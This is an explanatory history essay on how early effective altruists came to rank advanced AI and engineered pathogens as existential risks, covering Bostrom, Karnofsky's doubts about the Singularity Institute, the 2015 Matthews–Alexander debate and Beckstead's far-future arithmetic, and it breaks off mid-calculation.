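# Why early effective altruists came to treat advanced AI and engineered pathogens as existential risks

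## The early effective altruists and the idea of an existential risk

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find and act on the ways of doing the most good with their money and time. In its early years, its best-known advice was to give to charities that hand out malaria nets or treat intestinal worms in poor countries. Between about 2007 and 2016, though, many of its members came to believe that an artificial intelligence humans could not control and a disease deliberately built or altered in a laboratory, dangers most people knew only from science fiction, were among the world's most pressing problems. They called these existential risks, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had defined as dangers that threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Others in the same circles thought this was a mistake,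 some after examining it carefully.

### The groups that merged

In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Anthis (2022), who took part as a teenager, counts at least four communities that merged to form the movement between 2008 and 2012.

One early group began with colleagues in finance who wanted to know which charities were worth their money and found that good data often didn't exist. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left to research charities full time, and in 2007 they set up the charity evaluator GiveWell with funding from the others. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, GiveWell funded only global health and development before 2014.

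Another group formed in Oxford around the philosopher Toby Ord. His friends used to retort that if he believed his own ethics, he should give all his money to people starving in Africa, and he came to think they had a point. He calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so an academic who lived like a student and donated the rest of their income could pay to cure about 42,000 people over a career. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with Bernadette Young and William MacAskill, a graduate student then called Will Crouch. Its members pledged at least a tenth of their income, and 64 people joined in the first year. In 2011 MacAskill and another Oxford student, Ben Todd, founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named after the number of hours in a working life.

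The remaining two communities were mostly online. The Singularity Institute, a research charity founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, formed around the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's worries about AI. Many of its supporters read the blogs Overcoming Bias and, later, LessWrong, which were mostly about how to reason well. Felicifia was a forum for utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Ord, MacAskill and many people who later worked for the movement's organisations posted there.

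Bostrom was based at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose history Ough (2025) tells in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. In 2005 James Martin, who had made his money in computing, gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for a few researchers for three years. Their early work was mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI became the main focus only in the 2010s. Bostrom and Yudkowsky already knew each other from the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to radically extend life and human abilities). *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) traces much of what both men later published to discussions on the group's mailing list, which started in 1991.

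### Who belonged to more than one

Ord is the clearest case of overlap. He was one of Bostrom's first hires, and according to Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, he was at the institute in 2007 when he had the idea for his poverty charity. Bostrom helped with the charity's first logo.

Nick Beckstead helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers University in 2010, and was soon writing a dissertation arguing that the far future is overwhelmingly important. Ord credits Jason Matheny with showing him how to compare charities by public-health measures, and Matheny was already arguing in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the cheapest way to save lives. Robert Wiblin blogged about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns from 2009 and ran the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2013 to 2015.

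GiveWell kept slightly more distance. Karnofsky read both blogs and had talked with the Singularity Institute's president, and in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) he announced that he would attend the conference of that name. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. Some less prominent people in the movement were undecided. *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup* (2012) lists a mathematician from Berkeley who could not choose between existential risks and malaria nets.

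The name "effective altruism" has two separate origins. In 2003, a page headed "EffectiveAltruism" appeared on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about a possible technological singularity. Its writer held that working towards the singularity did more good than giving to an AIDS foundation. The Oxford group later chose the phrase by vote while looking for a legal name to cover its two charities. *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014) lists seventeen voters, including Ord and Beckstead, and the *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the vote to 5 December 2011.

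| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute | Anthis |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes his definition of existential risk | Bostrom |
| 2003 | Bostrom argues that delay in settling space has an astronomical cost in lives | EA Forum |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens | Ough |
| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld found GiveWell; Ord floats Giving What We Can online | Gleiberman |
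| November 2009 | Giving What We Can launches | EA Forum |
| June 2010 | Karnofsky declines to recommend the Singularity Institute | GiveWell |
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours starts; GiveWell opens GiveWell Labs to look at unproven causes | Gleiberman |
| February 2012 | The Centre for Effective Altruism launches | Gleiberman |
| 2013 | Beckstead publishes his thesis; the first Effective Altruism Summit meets near San Francisco | EA Forum |
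| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; GiveWell Labs becomes the Open Philanthropy Project | EA Forum |
| 2015 | MacAskill and the philosopher Peter Singer publish popular books on the movement | EA Forum |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a priority; 80,000 Hours puts AI and existential risk at the top of its list of problems | Gleiberman |

### What counts as existential

Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly they affect each person. Some risks are endurable, such as a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local), or a thinning ozone layer (global). Others are terminal, such as a fatal car crash (personal) or a genocide (local). Existential risks are both global and terminal, and Bostrom defined them as those where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently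 and drastically curtail its potential".

So a disaster can be an existential risk without killing everyone, provided humanity could never recover from it. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as an endurable risk, however horrific, because humanity could eventually recover, and he excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan for the same reason. He used subjective probability, meaning the best estimate anyone could make at the time. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still called the test an existential risk because the people who had to decide did not know that then.

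Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, by accident or by design. For example, a terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads silently for a long time before it kills. In a "crunch", people live on but never reach posthumanity, Bostrom's term for a far more capable successor to the present human condition. Civilisation might collapse, for example, after using up the easily mined coal and oil, leaving the survivors without them. In a "shriek", a posthuman world realises only a very small part of what would have been worth having, as it would under a repressive global regime that nobody could ever remove. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, perhaps because evolution keeps favouring those who care about them least.

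AI appears in two of the classes, bangs and shrieks. In the bang, a superintelligent machine given the wrong goal turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. In the shriek, a machine with faulty goals takes over and carries them out. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth and the engineered pathogen fifth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Still, the list could seem like science fiction to a reader new to the subject.

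A global catastrophic risk is a broader and more familiar idea, covering any risk of serious damage on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a web page for a conference and book of that name, left the boundary vague on purpose. It counted an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people but not an earthquake that killed 10,000, and the institute saw no need yet for an exact line between them. That pandemic would not be existential, because humanity would recover from it. Someone can therefore want to spend heavily on preventing pandemics without having a view about humanity's long-run potential. In practice people blurred the terms. GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014) explained existential risk as the risk of complete human extinction, which omits the second half of Bostrom's definition.

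### Two tools for comparing causes

The early effective altruists used expected value to compare work on remote disasters with buying malaria nets. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can either pay for a programme that will certainly save 10 lives or back research that has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 5,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The programme has an expected value of 10 lives, and the research has an expected value of 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 lives. By this measure the research is five times better, even though it would fail 99 times out of 100.

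Beckstead did the same calculation for extinction in the comments under Karnofsky's 2010 post. He wrote that lowering the chance of an existential disaster by 1 percent would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people already alive. He also thought it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could lower the chance by one in a billion. With seven billion people alive, that comes to seven expected lives, a modest number beside Ord's 42,000 people cured of blindness. Beckstead meant one in a billion as a lower bound, not a best guess. But the calculation shows that the case for existential risk needed either a much larger effect per donor or some weight on people not yet born. Karnofsky did not dispute the arithmetic. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers, but he had no such confidence for the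 projects he had discussed.

A contributor to the Felicifia thread *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks* noticed another difficulty. If extrapolated blindly, the figures implied that society should spend more than its entire economic output on preventing extinction. Asking what the next dollar would achieve avoids this problem, since each extra dollar eventually does less than the one before.

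The three-part test of a cause is a rough way of asking that. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort others already put in. The test is often written as a product:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

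The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the middle terms cancel. Neglectedness can greatly affect the result. A million dollars doubles the budget of a field that spends a million a year, but adds only 0.1 percent to the budget of a field that spends a billion. Commenters on Kaufman's *When Did EA Start?* (2023) traced the test to Karnofsky's writing of about 2012 and to a version by the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt a year or so later. They also found a 2008 forerunner by Edward Miller, a Felicifia user, who called his criteria utility, attainability and obscurity.

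Obscurity counts in a cause's favour on this test. A subject that respectable people laughed at was likely to be short of money and researchers, so the first serious researchers might achieve a great deal if there was anything useful for them to do. In 2010 Karnofsky accepted that AI risk was important but doubted that researchers could do anything useful about it.

### Was it only about poverty until 2015?

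Many effective altruists supported work on existential risk or the far future before 2015. Press accounts often date this interest to around that year, when Silicon Valley money and Bostrom's ideas supposedly drew a group of frugal donors away from buying malaria nets. *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity* (MacAskill 2012) reported that, of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, 34 percent planned to give to existential risk reduction and 61 percent to global poverty. This is thin evidence, about nine people against sixteen, and MacAskill presented it to LessWrong's readers as part of a case for funding his own organisations. The EA Forum history gives stronger evidence from the first survey of the movement, in 2014. Of the 813 members who answered, 71 percent supported work on global poverty and 54 percent supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. Respondents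 could choose several causes, so this second majority includes many people whose first concern was poverty.

Gleiberman goes further, arguing that existential risk was the founders' real project from the beginning and that they publicly emphasized poverty to attract recruits. She has evidence that their public message differed from their own interests. Beckstead spoke to the press in 2010 and 2011 as a campaigner against poverty while his own research was turning to extinction, and the Giving What We Can pledge of that time mentioned only poverty in developing countries. Her evidence that this was a deliberate strategy is weaker. She worked from thousands of texts that the movement's members had posted openly online and chose not to interview them, so she can show what people wrote and for whom, but less easily why. The leaders were also not united. Karnofsky publicly turned down the Singularity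 Institute in 2010 and said in January 2012 that he stood by that decision. One commenter on Kaufman's essay suggests a more ordinary explanation, that people argued openly about which causes were best and slowly came to favor the long-term ones.

The common story is roughly right about the movement's money and public image. In *A Name for a Movement?* (2012), Kaufman, a programmer and donor in Boston, included GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours in his list of the groups that made up the young movement, but not the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Three years later he told the movement's main conference that global poverty was the best thing to work on, apart from building the movement itself. In *Revisiting why global poverty* (2022), he was unhappy with what he had said in that talk about existential risk.

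## The case for setting unusual risks aside

### What GiveWell asked of a charity

In its early years, GiveWell looked for charities that had strong evidence that their work improved people's lives, did a great deal of good for each dollar, and had room for more funding, meaning useful work waiting that further donations would pay for. GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2012) also required charities to share enough detail for GiveWell to check these things. GiveWell wrote its recommendations for ordinary donors, who rarely had the time or expertise to investigate a charity themselves.

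Under GiveWell's *Criteria for evaluating programs* (2010), a type of aid could look promising because it had a record of success or because experts who had set out to compare programmes recommended it. Malaria nets do well on such a test because researchers can hand out nets in some villages and not in others, count the deaths in each, and divide the cost of the nets by the number of lives saved.

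No charity can measure its effect on the risk of human extinction. Extinction has never happened, so no charity has a record of preventing it, and there is no second Earth to use for comparison. If a charity's research did save the world, its donors would see the same result as donors to a charity that achieved nothing, because the world would still be there in both cases. Without a measured effect, any figure for the cost per life saved is a guess. Some related work produces results that can be counted, such as the asteroids a telescope has found, but those are not lives saved. A charity working on extinction could show that it had room for more funding and be open about what it did, but it could not show that the work did any good.

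Karnofsky agreed with a reader of his 2010 post on GiveWell's blog who pointed out that the usual methods did not suit the problem of making AI safe. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Transparency and accountability*, noted that nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, in "cities destroyed per year" while it was under way. This is a good argument that work can have value even when it can't be measured. But GiveWell's standard was about what a donor could have good reason to believe, and a donor may be unable to tell halfway through a project whether it will eventually work.

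GiveWell's own experience also gave it reasons to be strict. In its first search, in 2007 and 2008, it asked charities to make the case for themselves. *Updated thoughts on our key criteria* reported in 2012 that GiveWell had found very few charities, in that search or later ones, that could demonstrate their effect with their own data. Even in global health, where results are easiest to count, its cost-effectiveness estimates were very sensitive to small changes in basic assumptions. If charities that treat patients now often can't show that they help, a donor has good reason to be wary of one whose results nobody will see for decades.

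GiveWell still compared charities when information was poor. It likened its approach to investigative journalism, looking at a charity from as many angles as possible to find places where the charity's story could be checked against reality. It also preferred simple forms of help. In an early post, *Philanthropy strikes back*, Karnofsky wanted helping individuals to be the default, with "a higher burden of proof" for more difficult and ambitious methods.

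Work on AI could fail this standard and still be worthwhile. The same standard would have ruled out much scientific research and political advocacy, yet GiveWell's *Criteria and Summary of Process* (2014) lists both among the things the Open Philanthropy Project was willing to fund, along with projects that had no precedent. Karnofsky had other reasons for keeping his distance from AI risk.

### Karnofsky's reasons

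*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016, describes what he believed between 2007 and 2012. By 2016 he had come to think the risk from AI was real, so he may have remembered his earlier view as tidier than it was. But most of the reasons he gave for it also appear in his comments and interviews from 2010 and 2011.

Karnofsky accepted that extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle and that nobody should assume its aims would match human values. When he interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute in February 2011, he told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views but still doubted that their work would help (Karnofsky, 2011).

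Karnofsky gave the most weight to the lack of expert support. He knew little about AI research and felt unqualified to judge the Institute's arguments, so he looked at how better-qualified people had reacted. The well-known ones mostly ignored the arguments, and the ones he knew personally disagreed with them for much the same reasons he did. He assumed that any really important subject would have a community of experts. If those experts did not support the Institute, he thought the most likely explanation was that they had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to write down.

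The Institute's staff replied that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, found nobody, and become a donor. His search was a sensible way to test Karnofsky's guess, though a few days of conversations could not rule out a good rebuttal. Karnofsky had not heard of Tallinn's support and said that talking to him might change his mind.

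Karnofsky also distrusted the arguments because they were short and abstract and reached extreme conclusions. His example was an essay of about five pages in which Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should simply aim to minimise existential risk. Friends with whom Karnofsky shared such arguments generally found the arguments crazy in a way that was hard to refute. In the comments on his 2010 post he had called them "non-contingent", meaning that they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. Such an argument may be correct, but it can't help a donor choose between projects if it supports good and bad ones equally.

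In the same comments, Karnofsky also said that a project against extinction had to improve humanity's chances of survival by more than everyday good works do. Everyday good works add to the world's resources and skills, which he thought also helped humanity survive. Funding schools or clinics may therefore do a little to prevent extinction, and the people running an AI charity would have to show that they were doing more.

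It also seemed too early to prepare for a technology that nobody yet understood. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of a phone call and emails, Karnofsky compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He said he felt like someone with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing was much worse than starting too soon, and he compared the task to defusing a bomb.

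Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted the bomb comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they expected, and their attempts to defuse it might be what was most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may have nothing useful to offer the bomb squad, and should work on other important problems instead. Tallinn had a good answer to the complaint that the work was too early, since a small chance of helping is worth a lot if the danger is that large, but he had less of an answer to Amodei's worry that people acting in ignorance might do harm. According to *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky came away thinking that he and Tallinn disagreed mainly about philosophy and how people would behave, and much less about computer science.

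These doubts rested on a general view of how people get things right. In 2007 Karnofsky thought that any one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable, and that good ideas came mostly from feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes, make small adjustments and repeat this many times. For example, if a charity finds that families are leaving its malaria nets in the packaging, it can change how it delivers them next month. But a theorist who has misunderstood what advanced AI will be like might not find out for 30 years, and by then it might be too late.

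Because the work offered so little feedback, Karnofsky wanted the Institute's staff to test themselves in other ways. He told them in 2011 that he saw few impressive achievements, such as patents or commercial products, and that their publications were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned. If they had unusual insight into machine intelligence, he thought, they should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software.

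They replied that knowledge of general use for building AI could be dangerous to release. They also said they had often changed course, as when Yudkowsky was creating a programming language called Flare and decided it was the wrong problem. Tallinn thought the demand for products was like refusing a cure for a fatal illness unless it had some other use. The point about danger is fair, because a group that fears a technology can't easily prove itself by advancing it. But it doesn't explain the shortage of other achievements, which some of the Institute's own audience noticed. In *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, a LessWrong reader wrote that even someone who accepted all the Institute's premises would not see it doing anything particularly impressive.

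In the interview, the Institute also failed to show that it could use more money, the one part of GiveWell's old standard it might have met. It was spending around $500,000 a year and had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from the investor Peter Thiel. Its staff said they had no immediate plans for using substantially more. Its representatives later implied that it could use more money, but Karnofsky wrote in January 2012 that they had not shown an interest in explaining how.

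### Was it only discomfort with strange ideas?

Many of the people who had introduced Karnofsky to AI risk thought he was relying on an "absurdity heuristic", the habit of judging a claim false because it sounds outlandish. In his Open Philanthropy essay he admitted that this might have been a factor, "even a major one", but he had known about the danger at the time and had thought hard about whether he was making that mistake. He said his conscious reasoning was based on the people raising the concern, who had very unusual conclusions, simple arguments and little practical success. He inferred that they lacked the habits of mind that successful people use to catch their mistakes, and so were probably missing something, even if he couldn't say what.

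He also distrusted his own tastes. He enjoyed the style of argument on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and he worried that he and the people there gave too much weight to any argument that someone could express in that style. He tried to become more like people who had accomplished things and less like people who merely talked the way he did.

There are good reasons to believe him. He applied the same test to conventional causes, and suspected that most charities and ambitious foundations were ineffective because they got so little useful feedback. People who reject an idea only because it seems odd also don't usually say what would change their minds, but in 2011 he told the Institute that things like endorsements, publications and commercially useful inventions would raise his opinion of it.

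Still, the two kinds of reasoning are harder to separate than he suggested. Experts' silence is strong evidence against a claim if they have studied it and found it unconvincing, but very weak evidence if they never looked, and they may not have looked because the claim sounds silly. If so, Karnofsky was partly counting other people's discomfort as evidence, even if he had set aside his own. He later decided that he had misread the experts' silence, but in 2011 he had some reason to read it that way, because the technical people he knew had given him actual objections.

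### The Singularity Institute in 2012

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell still did not recommend it. His main technical objection was that its staff had neglected the possibility of an AI that works as a tool, giving advice without acting on it. But about half of his case was about the organisation. Donors to the Institute had to rely more on the quality of its staff than donors to a charity that hands out bed nets, because the Institute was attempting something new, while the net charity was repeating something that had worked before.

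Karnofsky had read a very large proportion of what the Singularity Institute had published and found no clear response to his main objections. He counted this against its competence as well as its arguments, because raising awareness of AI risk was one of its major goals. Supporters pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers, but he could find no public statement in which either man agreed with the Institute's specific views, and from watching them speak he thought they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions.

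Karnofsky was also bothered that the staff seemed to believe they reasoned better than other people, well enough to set up a separate group to train the public. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and liked them, but he thought they no more proved skill at reasoning than enjoyable essays about basketball would prove that the writer could play. As evidence, he wanted successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. These are rough measures, since plenty of careful thinkers never get rich or win prizes. His worry about the consequences was more persuasive. People who are sure they reason better than others may hire those who already agree with them, and may blame outsiders who reject their arguments.

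The Institute's activities also did not seem to fit its purpose. It wanted to build a safe AI or develop the theory that would let others do so, yet its core staff seemed to spend more effort on blog posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky was planning popular books. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 percent of that year's $541,080 budget. Karnofsky thought a loss this large at such a small organisation meant a major failure in hiring or financial controls, and that the Institute had not explained it properly in public.

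Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong but not clearly answered in the Institute's writing. He had strong reason to defend the Institute, so his agreement is good evidence that Karnofsky described its past fairly. Karnofsky counted the reply significantly in the Institute's favour. He also thought the new leaders were an improvement and praised the staff's sincere wish to help the world.

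In the same post, he still called the search for ways to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those that might cause extinction, a "relatively high-potential cause", and said that GiveWell Labs would look into it. But he didn't accept that donors who cared about a cause had to support the only organisation working on it. They could put their money in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which they could recommend grants later, and make clear that they were saving it for existential risk. He thought this would do more for the Institute's own mission than a donation, because it would give the Institute a reason to improve and would leave money for anyone who later offered a better plan.

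The sceptics are most convincing when they argue that donors should wait for an organisation with a record of success. A donor could accept this while believing that AI might one day kill everyone, and could change their mind if a better organisation appeared. But organisations need money to build such a record, and if every donor waits, nobody funds that work.

### Matthews, Alexander and the made-up numbers

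By 2015 the sceptics worried instead that existential risk was becoming too popular within the movement. Dylan Matthews, a writer for the news site Vox, went to the Effective Altruism Global conference, held from 31 July to 2 August at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. He left worried and explained why in an article that also appeared as NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews was sympathetic to the movement. He cared deeply about animal welfare, and according to Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, he had written about half of Carey's favourite journalism on effective altruism. The title of a later article, *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), suggests that he has since changed his mind.

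In 2015, though, he feared that AI would draw the movement away from global poverty and animals. He blamed this partly on its membership. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes him as saying that its ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members". In his view, white men from the technology industry dominated the movement and had persuaded each other that the world's most important problem was about computers.

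People's backgrounds do influence what they notice, which was a reason to check their arguments carefully but not to think them wrong. Defenders also thought Matthews had given a misleading picture of the movement. *Effective altruism is a big tent* pointed out that GiveWell, Giving What We Can and others still worked mainly on poverty. Just before the panel on existential risk that Matthews focused on, the conference had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving towards education, development and renewable energy. But Matthews had a point about where the movement was heading. Within about a year, both Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours had made AI a priority. This doesn't show that AI crowded out poverty charities, since it could happen without them losing any money.

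Matthews also objected to how people at the conference defended the cause. When he questioned whether they could do anything about AI, they commonly replied that even a very small chance of success mattered more than global poverty, because as many as 10^52 people might live in the future. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints his answer that people could use this logic to defend just about anything.

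Matthews did not believe that anyone understood the risks well enough to know the probabilities. Suppose a $1,000 donation to the Institute, by then called MIRI, lowers the chance of an AI disaster by 10^-17, or one in a hundred million billion. Multiplied by 10^52 lives, that saves 10^35 expected lives and makes the donation extraordinarily good. But the true figure might have around 50 more zeros after the decimal point, in which case the donation saves less than a trillionth of an expected life.

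Scott Alexander replied within days in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agreed that arguments from tiny probabilities were shaky, but said that people who worked on AI risk rarely used them. He also thought Matthews had picked his smaller number, which Alexander read as 10^-66, without considering what it meant. To show how small it is, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado picks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. A newspaper lands on his body, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and he turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event and got 10^-65, so if Matthews's number were right, this story would be ten times as likely as a donation preventing disaster.

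Alexander accepted that people have to make up numbers like these. He only wanted the numbers to be believable, because rough guesses can settle a question when the gap between the options is large. His example was an 80,000 Hours estimate that a typical doctor adds about four years of healthy life to patients for each year of work, while a tenth of the doctor's salary, given to the best charities, could add about 300. Even if the first figure were 50 times too low, the donation would do more good.

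Alexander was right that 10^-66 is not a believable estimate. With 10^52 lives at stake, even a 10^-52 chance of saving them amounts to one expected life saved, so making the probability smaller is a poor way to resist the argument. But Matthews could have made his point without such a tiny number. A donation might also make a disaster more likely, as a commenter on GiveWell's blog had suggested in 2010. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that the Institute's work would probably make no difference, but that if it did, it would increase the risk of extinction. If a donor can't tell whether a project helps or harms, multiplying by 10^52 only makes the uncertainty larger, and Alexander's tornado example doesn't address this problem.

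Alexander's other argument was about consistency. Someone could object to animal welfare as Matthews had objected to AI, by asking how anyone could worry about chickens while millions of families were trying to live on the minimum wage, and by adding that the subject put off everyone except white men. Effective altruists had asked people to trust surprising calculations about malaria, worms and chickens, and Alexander thought they couldn't then add zeros to a calculation just because they disliked its result. But he didn't think everyone had to act fully on such calculations. He gave less than a third of his own donations to charities working on existential risk, and admitted that he could not justify the figure.

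## The size of the future as a reason to prevent extinction

In 2015 Matthews heard the figure of 10^52 future lives, which was part of an argument that philosophers had been developing since the 1980s. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The first is clearly better than the second, and the second is clearly better than the third. Parfit asked which difference is greater.

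Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors than between the two wars. If only the deaths matter, they are right. In a world of seven billion, killing 99 per cent means 6.93 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds only 70 million. But Parfit believed that losing the last 1 per cent would be much worse. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so killing the survivors would prevent almost all of civilisation's possible history. If that whole history were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second.

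### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss, assuming that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. By one estimate, an advanced civilisation could get 10^42 computer operations per second out of each star, and a human brain performs about 10^17. Each star could therefore power about 10^25 simulated human minds, and the supercluster about 10^38. If a life lasts roughly a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^38 lives, or 10^29 per second.

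Some people doubt that a person could exist in a computer, so Bostrom also gave a figure for biological humans. If 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23, and each second of delay in colonizing it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He thought the exact numbers didn't matter as long as they were huge.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, although this argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today could hasten or delay the settlement of space by years or decades at most. A ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of the billion-year future that extinction would eliminate. By his reckoning, lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Utilitarians could therefore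 simplify their theory to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

Bostrom's short essay, which Karnofsky distrusted, set out what utilitarians should aim at but not which projects would achieve it. Some readers nevertheless took it as advice about giving. In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on his Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) wrote that on most reasonable ethical systems Bostrom's argument would direct philanthropy mainly towards preventing extinction. The meaning of the essay's title also changed. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase typically mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

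### What Beckstead added

Beckstead (2013) made the case in his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He was part of the effective altruism movement when he wrote it, and MacAskill read every chapter. MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013) lists him as a former director of research at Giving What We Can, a former summer analyst at GiveWell, a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a new research fellow at Bostrom's institute.

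Beckstead divided history into long periods, such as centuries, and made four assumptions about their value:

- Period independence: how much good a period adds does not, by and large, depend on what happens in other periods.
- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens.
- Temporal impartiality: a period's value does not depend on when it occurs.
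- Risk neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

He defended period independence by imagining world leaders who decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mostly for the sake of future generations. They then learn that a vast and happy civilisation, now out of reach, planted life on Earth long ago. It would be strange for them to decide the system matters less because the universe has already contained so many good lives. He defended temporal impartiality with an example from Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, either 10 or 110 years later. An economist who discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would have to call the earlier injury more than a hundred times worse.

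Beckstead put the chance that humanity or its descendants last a billion years at 1 per cent or more. If they do, he gave at least a 1 per cent chance that they spread to other stars and last 100 trillion years. Multiplying the two probabilities by 100 trillion years gives an expected future of 10 billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would therefore be worth 10,000 years of civilisation, a hundred times as much as making the present century go twice as well.

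He reached the same conclusion as Bostrom from weaker moral assumptions. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), in which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend the view that the long-run future should be a key moral priority, describes his assumptions as somewhat broader than Bostrom's. They are even compatible with a theory on which adding people with barely tolerable lives makes the world worse, a claim a total utilitarian would deny.

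Beckstead also widened the goal beyond preventing extinction, which he treated as one example of a "trajectory change", a lasting change in how the future unfolds. Slightly better moral values, if later generations kept them, could improve the whole future by a small fraction, and might be easier to bring about than preventing extinction. He did not think his argument settled whether to work on particular dangers, such as AI, or on broad improvements, such as education. In one rough calculation, he estimated that speeding up the world's development by a year would lower the risk of extinction through nuclear war by one in 100 million, which was worth 100 expected years of civilisation, but he accepted that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years instead.

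### A worked comparison

Suppose a proven charity could save 1,000 lives with a certain sum of money, and spending the same sum on research would lower the chance of extinction this century by one in 100 million. Both numbers are invented. If we count only the seven billion people alive in the early 2010s, as Beckstead did in his 2010 comment, the research saves 70 expected lives, so the charity does about 14 times as much good.

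Now include future people, but leave out the stars. Suppose that if humanity avoids extinction this century, it has a 1 per cent chance of lasting another billion years and otherwise has no future worth counting. That makes 10 million expected years. A steady population of seven billion who each live to 70 has 100 million births a year, so the research also makes possible:

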